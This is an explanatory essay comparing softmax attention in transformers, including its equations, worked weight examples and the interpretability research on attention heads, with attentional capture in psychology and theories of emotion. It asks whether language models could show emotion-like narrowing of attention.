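# Transformer attention and attentional capture in theories of emotion

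## Why the word "attention" matters to the question of machine emotion

"Attention" is a technical term in both psychology and engineering. Psychologists use it for how a person or an animal selects some information or activity over others (psychological attention). Engineers use it for an operation in the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. That operation mixes information between the words of a text, using weights that sum to one, and is called softmax attention after the function that produces the weights. Many theories of emotion hold that an emotion captures psychological attention and puts one concern ahead of the rest. Researchers have recently reported emotion-like states in language models, whose central component is softmax attention. Because the two kinds of attention share a name, a reader could easily suppose that these models already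 have part of an emotion built in, but whether they do depends on what each kind of attention does.

In one case, a person is writing a budget memo in an office when the fire alarm goes off. She stops mid-sentence and looks for smoke and for the door. If a colleague now asks her about the travel budget, she may not take in the question. In another case, a user gives a language model a finished budget memo and asks for a short summary. Among the lines on salaries, rent and travel, one reports that a fire has broken out in the building's storeroom, and the model produces the summary.

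That summary may well mention the fire, but this would not make the cases alike, because even a calm clerk would mention the most unusual thing in the memo. The first case is emotional because the alarm affects everything else the writer was doing. For the second case to resemble it, the line about the fire would have to change how the model processes the rest of the memo. The salary figures would have to lose some of their influence, even though the user asked only about the budget, and the change would have to persist after the line that caused it.

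The match is imperfect. An alarm is loud, whereas a line of text can stand out to the network only by its content. The alarm also signals danger to the writer, while the storeroom fire does not endanger the model. A closer human counterpart would be a clerk in another city who summarises the same memo and may or may not feel a jolt at that line. The alarm is still the better starting point because hardly anyone would dispute its effect on the writer.

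### What happens inside the model

A language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German.

The network first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (512 of them in the standard version of that first transformer), and adds further numbers that encode the token's place in the text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a typical language model each layer performs two steps. Softmax attention carries information from one token position to another, so that the vector at "storeroom" can pick up something from "fire". A small feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Neither step throws away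 the vector it receives. Each one computes an update and adds it on:

x → x + update(x)

Each token position therefore has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to.

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to next-token prediction. To write a summary, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so a summary of eighty tokens takes eighty forward passes. A mask prevents each position from drawing on later ones. If the salary figures come before the line about the fire, the network computes their vectors without using that line, which can affect only the vectors of later lines and the summary. The alarm differs here too, because after it sounds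 the writer can look back at a paragraph she has already finished and find that it no longer interests her.

A transformer applies the same layers in the same order to every text, so a token in the line about the fire passes through as many layers as a token in a line about stationery. The network's learned parameters also stay fixed while it processes the memo, but its activations change. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, draws on this difference in asking whether language models have valenced states, meaning states that are pleasant or unpleasant. Because such states come and go, as the pain of a stubbed toe does, he looks for their counterparts in a model's activations rather than in its stored parameters. An emotional reaction to one line of a memo would also have to be in the activations.

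### What happens to the person at the desk

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Attention* ties psychological attention to the "selective directedness of our mental lives" and reports a long disagreement over where the selectivity comes from. The psychologist Donald Broadbent gave the most influential answer in 1958, using the telephone exchange as his model. He proposed that a large-capacity system in the brain handles everything that reaches the senses, a second system with much smaller capacity can take in only a little of it, and selection happens at the bottleneck between them. Some later theories do not rely on a capacity limit. According to one, people must select in order to keep to a single course of action. A writer cannot type and leave the building at the same time, so she must choose one even if her brain has capacity to spare.

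Attention can involve perception, action or thought, and it can be voluntary or involuntary. In 1689, John Locke reserved the word "study" for the voluntary kind, in which the mind chooses to fix on an idea and does not let other ideas distract it. A writer concentrating on a draft is in this state until an alarm sounds. The alarm then causes what psychologists call attentional capture, the involuntary selection of an item that the current task did not require.

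Psychologists have had doubts about the word "attention". Broadbent complained in 1982 that it had come to stand for "a mysterious asset or energy", and many of his successors treat attention as a broad area of research that covers several separate mechanisms. Since there is no one agreed human mechanism to compare with the transformer's, a comparison has to be based on what selection does: which items are selected, which others they are selected over, and what happens to the task.

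An emotion episode contains more than a shift of attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) breaks one down into parts using the example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. The same parts appear when an alarm interrupts a writer working on a memo at her desk. She appraises the alarm as a sign of danger. Her heart speeds up, she has an unpleasant feeling, and her face shows it. She is ready to leave, and her attention moves from the memo to the exit.

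The appraisal separates an emotion from a reflex. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies the startle response as a reflex, a direct reaction to a stimulus, whereas an emotion depends on how the person understands the event. So the writer's jump at the first ring is not yet fear. If she remembers that her employer tests the alarm at this time every Tuesday, she may go back to her memo, slightly annoyed. Unlike moods, emotions have a particular cause and last only seconds or minutes.

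Theorists agree fairly well on this list of parts, but hardly at all on which ones are essential to an emotion. One tradition says the feeling is essential, another the evaluation, and a third the motivation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on emotion describes the motivational view of the psychologist Nico Frijda, for whom emotions are states of readiness to act that tend to take precedence over others, for instance by interrupting what the person is doing. This is close to a claim about attention, but none of the three traditions treats the shift of attention as the essence of emotion. If someone found such a shift in a language model, it would be one part of an emotion episode, and the other parts would need separate evidence.

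### Judging a system by how its processing is organised

A language model has no heart rate or face, and there is no agreed way to check whether it has feelings. Theorists who consider any of these essential to emotion can take the question little further. Other theories define an emotion by its causal role: what triggers it, how it affects the rest of the system's processing, and what behaviour results. They leave open what the system is made of, much as a heart and a steel pump both count as pumps despite their different materials.

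Biologists defined emotions by their function well before anyone applied this approach to software. *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* defines emotions as transient central states that bring about coordinated changes in experience, cognition, behaviour and physiology. Researchers can apply this definition to animals with bodies very unlike ours. *Disgust as a primary emotional system and its clinical relevance* describes the view of the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs, who separates an emotion, which he regards as a functional biological state, from the conscious feeling of it, the concept of it and the ability to talk about it. Separating emotion from the ability to talk about it complicates the question for language models, because they can talk about fear at length.

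In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, which reported that the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of emotion concepts that influence what it does. They used the term "functional emotions" but did not claim that the model feels anything. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), gives a reason to expect such a finding: training pushes a model to act like a character with human traits, and the model may naturally develop internal machinery that imitates human psychology as a result.

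Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, accept the functional standard and argue that Claude does not meet it. Both are psychologists, and they say explicitly that lacking a body, or even consciousness, would not count against a machine. They give the example of a group of people facing a common threat, whose collective attention narrows to the threat and whose decisions speed up, although the group has no single body in which the fear could reside. They require a system to interpret situations in a way that depends on context, and its processing to reorganise in response, with changes in attention, speed of decision and motivation that last as long as the episode. They give Claude partial credit for interpretation but find that it falls short on reorganisation, because each forward pass is "computationally fixed in its structure" and they see no narrowing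 of attention in it.

Williams reviewed the study of Claude and two others that make similar claims, and reached a more cautious conclusion. He points out that none of the three looked for effects on attention. The published evidence therefore shows only that such effects are untested, not that they are absent. Goldenberg and Gross argue from the model's architecture rather than from experiments on it. Their premise about the architecture is correct in that the sequence of operations does not vary. But the network computes its softmax attention weights afresh from each input text, so a line about a fire could in principle change how much every other line contributes. Whether that change would count as narrowed attention is a separate question that the architecture alone does not settle.

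Attention is a practical criterion for emotion because an experimenter can measure it in a subject that cannot speak. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* lists altered attention to threats as a measurable facet of fear, and Williams cites experiments on macaques, starlings, sheep and cattle that link negative states to heightened awareness of what is new or threatening. He also notes that intense pain draws people's attention away from tasks as simple as telling a high tone from a low one. Language models pose the opposite difficulty because they produce far too much speech. A novelist can write a terrified character while calm, and a network trained on human writing can produce terrified sentences without any disturbance in how it handles other material. Measuring such a disturbance would therefore provide evidence that the sentences do not. *Functional Emotion Without Character*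 (2026) similarly treats an emotion as organised dynamics in a system's internal states, and denies that a word, a label or a single vector could be an emotion.

It is harder to decide how much of the human pattern the criterion should require, which Williams calls the specificity problem. No language model can meet a criterion that requires the eyes to turn towards the threat, but if some inputs only have to influence the output more than others, every program that summarises a memo qualifies, including one that ranks sentences by length. Williams doubts that there is a single correct level and thinks the choice depends on why one is asking. The purpose here is to find out whether anything in a transformer has the same function as the alarm, so the criterion needs at least the features that distinguish the writer when the alarm is ringing from the writer choosing her next sentence.

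### How "attention" became a term in machine learning

The engineering term "attention" came from machine translation and had nothing to do with emotion. In 2014, the usual neural translation system had an encoder that compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector and a decoder that wrote the translation from that vector. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that the single vector was a bottleneck, especially for long sentences.

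Their remedy was to keep one vector for each source word. Before the decoder produces a word, a small network scores every source vector by how well it fits the decoder's current state. The system turns these scores into weights that sum to one and gives the decoder the weighted sum of the source vectors. The weights form an alignment, a record of which source words went into each word of the translation. In one of their examples, the English phrase "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne". The weight falls on "Area" while the decoder produces "zone", then moves back through the English one word at a time. The weight can also be spread over several source words. To translate "the man" as "l'homme", the decoder needs some weight on "man" even while it produces the article, because the form of the French article depends on the noun.

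Among models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the new system scored 26.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 17.82 for the older design. The paper's title and abstract describe aligning and searching. The word "attention" first appears after the equations, as an informal explanation: "Intuitively, this implements a mechanism of attention in the decoder." The choice of word is somewhat ironic, since Broadbent's selection exists because of a bottleneck and the translation weights were a way to remove one.

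The weights were then an addition to a recurrent network, which works through a sentence one word at a time and carries a memory forward. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence and let the positions in a text draw on one another directly, in parallel. Their larger model scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, more than 2 points above the best earlier systems, after three and a half days of training on eight processors. They also put the word "attention" in their title. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on transformers says that cognitive science did not directly inspire the architecture and calls the label "attention" potentially misleading.

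In 2014, attention weights had a narrow purpose, which was to set how much each English word contributed to the next French word in a translation. A transformer processing the budget memo runs a descendant of that operation at every token position in every layer, for both the line about the fire and the line about stationery.

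## How softmax attention works in a transformer

The 2014 translation system used a small neural network to score how well one position in a text fits another. The transformer instead uses a dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. Vaswani and colleagues preferred the dot product because it is much faster and needs less memory in practice, since highly optimised code for multiplying matrices already existed.

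### From vectors to scores

Take a single attention head in a single layer, during the forward pass that predicts the first word of the memo's summary. Call the last position in the text i, and let j stand for any position from the first up to i itself. The residual stream holds a vector xᵢ at the last position and a vector xⱼ at each position j. The head multiplies these vectors by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, whose entries the network learned in training:

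qᵢ = xᵢ W_Q

kⱼ = xⱼ W_K

vⱼ = xⱼ W_V

The results are the query qᵢ, the key kⱼ and the value vⱼ. The query and the keys determine how much weight position i gives to each position j, and the values are what the head then carries over to i. In the first transformer, queries, keys and values each had 64 entries, an eighth as many as a residual stream vector, so a head works on a small part of what the residual stream contains.

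*From Cognition to Computation* (Zhao, Xu and Gao, 2024) suggests thinking of queries as questions about words and of keys as the place where the answers are found. The analogy helps readers remember which is which, but the head computes both by multiplying vectors by matrices.

The score of position j for the query at i is the dot product of query and key, divided by a constant:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √dₖ

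Here dₖ is the number of entries in a key. With 64 entries the divisor is 8, so a dot product of 16 becomes a score of 2. Dividing offsets the tendency of dot products to grow with the number of entries. If the entries of queries and keys were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance dₖ, so with 64 entries, values around 8 or −8 would be common. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that values that large would make training difficult because of the next step, the softmax.

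Many current models also adjust queries and keys according to their position in the text, so the score for the same two words can change with the distance between them.

### From scores to shares

The softmax function turns the scores for one query into attention weights. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

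Here aᵢⱼ is the attention weight that position i gives to position j, exp(s) is e to the power s, and Σₘ is the sum over positions m from the first to i. The weights for each query lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

Suppose the head has only four keys, those of "budget", "fire", "the" and a comma, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0. The last column of the table shows what happens when the text also contains a fifth token with a score of 3.

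| Token | Score | exp(score) | Weight with four tokens | Weight with five tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| budget | 2 | 7.39 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| fire | 1 | 2.72 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| the | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| comma | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| fifth token | 3 | 20.09 | – | 0.62 |

The score of "budget" is 2 in both cases, but its weight falls from 0.61 to 0.23 because the total in the denominator grows from about 12.1 to about 32.2. The larger total shrinks every weight, and in this arithmetical sense tokens compete for shares.

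The fifth token multiplies every other weight by about 0.38, so "budget" still has 2.7 times the weight of "fire". Softmax uses only the tokens' scores, not their meanings, so "evacuate" and "subtotal" would get the same weight of 0.62 if they had the same score. A high-scoring token lowers the weights of the others in any text, so the salary figures could lose weight to the line about the fire without anything unusual happening in the network.

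The weights depend only on the differences between scores. If all five scores rose by 10, the weights would not change. A weight of 0.62 may therefore mean that a token fits the query well, or that it fits badly and the others fit worse. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to break a score down into its causes, but acknowledges that this does not directly explain the weights, since one may also need to know why a head gave little weight to the other positions.

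Without the divisor, the first four scores in the example would have been 16, 8, 0 and 0, and "budget" would have taken more than 0.999 of the weight. When the softmax is that lopsided, small changes in the parameters barely affect the weights. Training uses the effects of small changes to adjust the parameters, so it has little information to work with. Vaswani and colleagues included the divisor to avoid this problem.

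Softmax gives every token a weight above zero, and a head's weights must add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant. This helps to explain attention sinks, which are tokens, such as the first in a text, that receive a large share of the weight despite carrying little relevant meaning.

Softmax gives every position a weight above zero, except where the causal mask excludes later tokens. Before applying the softmax, the software sets the score of every position after i to minus infinity, and e to the power of minus infinity is 0. At the first position of the memo, the head can therefore give weight only to that position, which always gets a weight of 1, while at the last position it can distribute weight over the whole memo.

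### From shares to an update

The head now multiplies each value by its weight, adds the products together, and converts the sum to the size of the residual stream with a fourth learned matrix, W_O:

outputᵢ = (Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ) W_O

In the four-token example, the sum is 0.61 times the value of "budget", plus 0.22 times the value of "fire", plus 0.08 times each of the other two. The head adds this blend of all four values to the residual stream at position i.

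The blend changes only the vector at position i, which supplied the query. A large weight on an earlier token adds more of that token's value to the vector at position i. It doesn't change the earlier token's own vector or give that token any extra processing.

Textbooks usually write the whole operation in one line:

softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, with one row for each position. The ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of K so that the multiplication pairs every query with every key. This lets the software compute all the positions of the memo together.

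### Many heads in many layers

A layer contains several heads that run in parallel, each with its own four matrices. The first transformer had two halves, one for the source sentence and one for the translation, and each half had six layers with eight heads per layer. Most language models keep only a version of the second half and have many more layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, mention that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96. They also show that a layer's heads are independent of one another. The usual presentation joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies the joined vector by one large matrix, which is mathematically the same as letting each head add its own output to the residual stream.

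Vaswani and colleagues used several heads because a single head has to average the information it draws on. One head attending to both the verb and the subject of a sentence can only return a mixture of the two, whereas two heads can return them separately. Trained heads specialise to some extent. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of transformer research, describes how Clark and colleagues found heads in BERT, a Google language model, that link verbs to their direct objects or nouns to their determiners with more than 75% accuracy.

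Heads in different layers can also work together. Kamath and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and whose next sentence stops after the word "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". An early head carries information from the first "Aunt" to the token after it, so the vector at "Sally" records that this is an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", heads in later layers give a large weight to positions that hold an aunt's name and copy the name. Researchers call heads that continue a repeated pattern in this way induction heads. Elhage and colleagues examined small models with softmax attention but no feed-forward networks, and found induction heads only in models with at least two layers, since the second step depends on the first.

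For these reasons, we can infer only a limited amount from a low weight. In the example, "the" received 0.08 from one query in one head. If the memo has 400 tokens, a single head computes 80,200 weights for it, because each position attends to itself and every earlier position. A model with six layers of eight heads computes nearly four million. A token that gets almost no weight from one query may get a large weight from another query, in another head, or in a later layer. The token's own position also has a query in every head, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and its vector still goes through every feed-forward network.

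Other heads can make up for the missing weight. When Kamath and colleagues intervened in the Aunt Sally example, they had to alter roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. They suspect that when one head stops giving weight to "Sally", another in a later layer starts to. When they froze the weights of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many alterations to get the same effect. So a salary figure in the memo could lose its share of the weight in some heads and still have its full effect on the summary.

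### What stays fixed and what the input changes

The four matrices of every head, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, and the order of operations on which Goldenberg and Gross base their argument stay fixed after training. The queries, keys, values, scores and attention weights all depend on the input, and changing a single word can change a weight sharply. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026, *HeadVis*) found that one head of Claude 3.5 Haiku attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

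The same head shows how fixed matrices can produce such variable weights. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, although one city is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name gave more weight to the foreign city than to any other. This happens because W_Q and W_K turn country names into queries that point away from the keys of their own cities (the average cosine similarity is −0.47, where −1 means opposite directions), while the keys of foreign cities are neutral (0.01). Training fixed this geometry, but which city receives the most weight depends on the sentence. The pattern is less consistent on ordinary text, and Luger and colleagues say they only partly understand the head.

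Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to isolate the role of the attention weights. They imagine running a small model on a text, recording all its attention weights, and running it again with those weights held constant. If the model has one layer of softmax attention and no feed-forward networks, its output before the final conversion to probabilities is then a linear function of the tokens, so each token adds its own effect regardless of the others. In such a model, one token can alter the effect of another only through the attention weights. Full-sized models also have feed-forward networks, where the effect of one input can also depend on the others.

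Queries and keys are computed from the residual stream, so anything that changes the residual stream, including a vector that an experimenter adds, can change the attention weights.

### Why an attention weight is not the same as influence

What position j contributes to position i through one head is a product:

contribution = aᵢⱼ × (vⱼ W_O)

The second factor is the transformed value, the token's vector after the head has multiplied it by W_V and W_O. Suppose that in the four-token example the transformed value has length 1 for "budget" and length 4 for "fire". Then "budget" contributes a vector of length 0.61 and "fire" a vector of length about 0.9, even though "budget" has almost three times the weight.

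A head's effect on the answer depends on the direction of its output vector as well as its length. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) illustrates this with a question whose answer is the name "Yuki" and a text in which the relevant clue is "Eiffel Tower". In the paper's diagram, one head gives the clue a weight of 0.30 but raises the score of "Yuki" by about 0, because its output is unrelated to the answer. Another head gives the clue a weight of only 0.08 but raises the score by 1.3, because its matrices turn information about the tower into information about the person. Choosing between these heads by weight alone would therefore pick the wrong one.

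Researchers did not always make this distinction. Attention weights are easy to display as a heat map over a text, and after 2014 many papers presented such maps as explanations of what a model had done. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) disputed this practice, using models that classify texts or answer questions about them. In one example, a model rates a film review as negative and gives a large weight to the word "waste". Jain and Wallace constructed a very different set of weights that gave a large weight to "was" instead, and the model's prediction stayed the same.

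They also ranked the words in each text by attention weight and compared that ranking with other measures of importance, such as how much the prediction changes when a word is left out. The rank correlation with this measure, where 1 would mean identical rankings, was about 0.3 on IMDb film reviews and about 0.1 on a task that classifies messages as being about hockey or baseball.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing but objected to the swapped weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, and Jain and Wallace cut this connection by choosing new weights separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second set of weights that gives the same prediction does not refute the first, because the weights provide "an" explanation,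 not necessarily the only one.

Wiegreffe and Pinter forced the models to give every word the same weight, and on two news datasets performance hardly dropped (from 0.942 to 0.934 on the hockey and baseball task). They set those datasets aside, because a model that does not need its attention weights cannot be used to test whether such weights explain anything. They then gave the weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its neighbours. On the IMDb reviews this network scored 0.905 with weights from the trained model, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights they had trained to be as different as possible from the originals. On a medical dataset about anaemia, however, the deliberately different weights did just as well as the originals.

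Neither side had tested a transformer. Both worked mainly with recurrent networks, in which the vector at each word already contains information about its neighbours before the model applies any attention weights. This may partly explain the weak correlations, because Jain and Wallace found much stronger ones in a simpler model without that mixing. A transformer also mixes information between positions, in every layer. In the passage about Zambia, for example, an earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a", which nobody could have guessed from the word itself. Serrano and Smith (2019) took a middle position that has held up well. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, they concluded that attention weights are a noisy indicator of what matters to a model and "by no means a fail-safe" one.

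A year later, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, extended the discussion to transformers and added the missing factor, the length of the transformed value that each weight multiplies. They ran BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia and measured the length of each weighted, transformed value as well as the weight. Earlier work had found that BERT gives large weights to commas, full stops and the marker that separates two passages. Kobayashi and colleagues confirmed this but found that these tokens contribute little, because their transformed values are short. For the separator, a larger weight tends to go with a shorter transformed value (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two largely cancel out.

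Common words showed a similar pattern. Rarer words had longer transformed values (a correlation of 0.75), but a word's average attention weight had almost no relation to how common it was (0.06). BERT thus reduces the contribution of words like "the" mostly through their values, which a heat map of the weights would not show. Length is still an incomplete measure of influence, because a long vector may point in a direction that doesn't affect the output, as the first head's does in the "Yuki" example.

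### How researchers analyse attention heads now

Attention weights remain a common starting point for interpreting transformers. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention maps as a source of hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by intervening in the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) lists the main interventions. In ablation, researchers disable a component and measure what the model can no longer do. In activation patching, they replace some of the model's activations with those from another run and check whether the output changes accordingly.

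Gema and colleagues used ablation to test whether looking beyond attention weights helps identify the heads that matter for a task. Models had to answer questions about a fact hidden in a long text, where the answer did not repeat the question's wording. The researchers ranked the heads of several open models by how much each contributed to the correct answer, then disabled the top-ranked heads by replacing their queries with an average query. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, disabling 50 heads reduced the score from 0.401 to zero. An older method selected heads by checking whether the most heavily weighted token matched the answer, and disabling 50 of those heads reduced the score to 0.292.

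The comparison is less one-sided when both methods get the same statistical treatment. Ranking heads by weights alone then brought Qwen3-8B down to 0.148, and it did better than ranking by contribution on the largest Gemma model. So weights carry a good deal of information about which heads matter, but the amount varies by model.

Kamath and colleagues also explain where a weight comes from. They break the residual stream down into features, which are directions that correspond to recognisable concepts, and calculate how much each pairing of a query-side feature with a key-side feature adds to a score. In the Aunt Sally example, a feature for the names of aunts and uncles was important on the key side. When they removed it from the keys of the relevant heads and left the values alone, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other typical names for an aunt. This is direct evidence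 that the attention weights mattered to the output, because the change affected only how the weights were calculated.

Such work has limits. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention* points out that dozens of attention components may affect a single causal link between two features. A single experiment also tends to reveal only part of what a head does. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head that earlier research had identified as measuring line length, and found that it also connects the two halves of years such as 1776 and the pieces of long words. Even if a head gives a large weight to "fire" in the budget memo, it would be premature to call it a danger detector before seeing what it does with recipes and football reports.

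A heat map of the memo also could not show whether the line about the storeroom had displaced the salary figures. To test this, an experimenter would have to measure how much the salary figures contribute to the summary, replace the storeroom line with a dull one of the same length, and measure again. Even then, part of any difference might be the ordinary effect of one token scoring higher than another.

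## What psychologists mean by attentional capture

Psychologists study attentional capture by giving people a task, adding an irrelevant item, and comparing performance with and without it. An experimenter could run a similar comparison on the budget memo. Most research on attentional capture in people concerns vision, and much of it uses displays of coloured shapes because experimenters can control exactly how one shape differs from the rest.

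### Goals, salience and past experience

In goal-driven selection, the task determines what a person selects. Woodman (2026), in *Visual attention*, gives the example of a basketball player taking a shot, who looks at the small, still rim while the opposing fans jump and wave. In stimulus-driven selection, the person selects an item because it stands out, like a single yellow object among blue ones.

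Psychologists call an item that stands out salient, but they often use the word more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech. Luck, Gaspelin and colleagues (2021), in *Progress Toward Resolving the Attentional Capture Debate*, use it only for how much an item differs from its neighbours in simple visual features such as colour, size and brightness. By that definition, a snake is not salient just because it is dangerous. In the printed memo, the line about the storeroom fire is no more salient than the line about stationery, because both are in the same type.

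Some selection fits neither description. Massa, Crotty and colleagues point out in *Manipulating the reliability of target-color information modulates value-driven attentional capture* (2024) that past experience can make an inconspicuous item draw a person's attention and interfere with their goals. For example, someone who has just given up smoking may notice a cigarette packet at the edge of a crowded table.

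Many theories combine these influences in a priority map. This is a representation of the visual field in which every location has a level of activity, and attention goes first to the location with the highest level. In its simplest form:

priority = salience + match with current goals + effect of past experience

Suppose someone is looking for a blue folder on a desk with a red mug on it. With invented numbers, the folder might get 3 for salience and 3 for matching her goal, while the mug gets 5 for salience alone. Her attention goes to the folder because its total is 6 and the mug's is 5. If red things have recently earned her money, and this adds 2 to the mug's total, the mug has 7 and she looks at it first, although she still wants the folder.

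The models that Luck and colleagues compare are more complicated, because goals and experience can also strengthen or weaken the brain's response to a feature such as redness before the brain works out what stands out. Charles Folk and Roger Remington, who co-wrote the paper, doubt that the influences simply add up, because goals and habits differ in too many ways, including how flexible they are and how they change with age.

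Parts of this account have counterparts in the brain. In *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, Lindsay (2020) reports that cells in the lateral intraparietal area respond to salient items even when they are irrelevant to the task. Frontal areas that carry signals about the task respond less to such distractors.

### Two experiments with opposite results

Theeuwes (1992), in *Perceptual selectivity for color and form*, asked eight people to find a green circle among green squares. The display was a ring of five, seven or nine shapes, each containing a short line. Participants pressed one key if the line in the circle was vertical and another if it was horizontal. In half of the blocks, one of the squares was red. Participants knew that the red square was never the target, yet it slowed them by about 15 to 25 milliseconds, without a significant change in errors. Psychologists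 call an item that is unique in some respect a singleton, so they call this the additional-singleton task.

Each extra shape added only a few milliseconds to the search (2.2 without the red square and 6.1 with it). Neither figure differed reliably from zero, so participants apparently took in the whole ring at once. Another eight people looked for the same green circle among red circles, and a square among the circles did not slow them. Theeuwes attributed this to the colour difference being easier to see than the shape difference. When he made the two colours nearly alike, the odd colour no longer disturbed the search for a shape, but an odd shape now disturbed the search for a colour.

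Practice did not remove the effect either. Eight more people completed 1,728 trials after 288 practice trials, and the red square still slowed them. Theeuwes concluded that attention goes first to whatever stands out most, regardless of what the person is looking for. His groups were small, but each person completed hundreds of trials.

Folk, Remington and Johnston (1992), in *Involuntary Covert Orienting Is Contingent on Attentional Control Settings*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In their task, a cue flashed at one of several positions just before the target appeared. The cue did not predict the target's position, so participants had no reason to attend to it. If it drew their attention anyway, they should have responded faster to a target at the cue's position than to one elsewhere. This difference is called the cueing effect.

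When participants were looking for a target of a particular colour, a cue in that colour produced a cueing effect, but a cue that only appeared suddenly did not. When the target appeared suddenly, sudden cues had an effect and coloured cues had none. On this account, a task sets up a filter, and attention goes to anything that passes it, useful or not. For example, someone waiting for a phone call will look up when any phone in the office rings.

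In the additional-singleton task, an irrelevant red square slows people's search for a green circle, even though it should not pass a filter for green circles. In 1994 Bacon and Egeth suggested that people look for anything odd, because that is enough to find the target, so the odd colour draws their attention too. When Bacon and Egeth mixed several other shapes into the display, people had to look for the target's particular shape, and the slowing shrank or disappeared.

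Theeuwes replied ten years later that the mixture of shapes had made everything in the display less conspicuous, including the odd colour. He added more circles to the same displays so that the target and the coloured item stood out again. The coloured item then captured attention again, even though people still had to find a diamond among squares and hexagons.

He also proposed that the cueing effects were missing because the cue comes before the target, so attention could go to the cue and leave again in time. *Testing the Attentional Dwelling Hypothesis of Attentional Capture* (Lamy, Darnell and colleagues, 2018) describes a related proposal, that attention stays at the cue's position until the person has identified or rejected the object that appears there. If the object is easy to reject, this adds almost no time to the response, and the experimenter sees no capture. Both explanations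 make it hard to prove that an item did not capture attention, since a brief enough shift of attention may have no detectable effect on response times.

### What the two sides now agree on

Luck and colleagues' 2021 paper is a joint statement by proponents of both positions and of a third in between. They agree that certain items, such as a sudden flash or a singleton colour, automatically generate a priority signal that captures attention unless something counteracts it, and that people can sometimes prevent the capture. Each side had to change its position to agree to this, since Folk and Remington had originally held that only items matching the task's filter capture attention, and Theeuwes had held that the filter doesn't affect what people select first.

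Some of the evidence for prevention comes from eye movements. In one experiment, people looked for a particular shape while another item in the display had a unique colour. Their first eye movement landed on that item less often than on an average distractor, even when it began after only about 175 milliseconds, as the fastest ones did. If the item had captured attention, their eyes would have gone to it more often. They did so when the task was changed so that the target was whichever shape differed from the rest.

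People learn to avoid capture by a distracting colour over several trials with that colour. Telling them in advance which colour to ignore does not let them suppress it straight away. In some experiments, researchers named a new colour to ignore before every trial, and that colour still captured attention. Folk and Remington think goals have more influence on capture than these results suggest, and they cite studies in which the filter worked even though the target's properties changed from trial to trial.

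The biggest disagreement in the joint paper is over how conspicuous an item can be before people fail to suppress it. Wang and Theeuwes repeated an earlier experiment and found that people suppressed the coloured item when the display had four items, but not when it had six. With ten, the coloured item captured attention. Steven Luck and Nicholas Gaspelin, who argue that people can suppress conspicuous items, had observed suppression with six items in their own experiments on eye movements.

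Researchers continued to disagree after the paper. Gaspelin and Luck, in *Progress and Remaining Issues*, replied to 16 commentaries on it. Lamy (2021), in *The attentional capture debate*, objected that the paper "glosses over important differences" between the accounts, and Eimer (2021), in *Why signal suppression cannot resolve the attentional capture debate*, rejected the proposed resolution. Anderson (2021), in *Time to stop calling it attentional “capture” and embrace a mechanistic understanding*, wanted to drop the word "capture" and study how the brain sets priorities.

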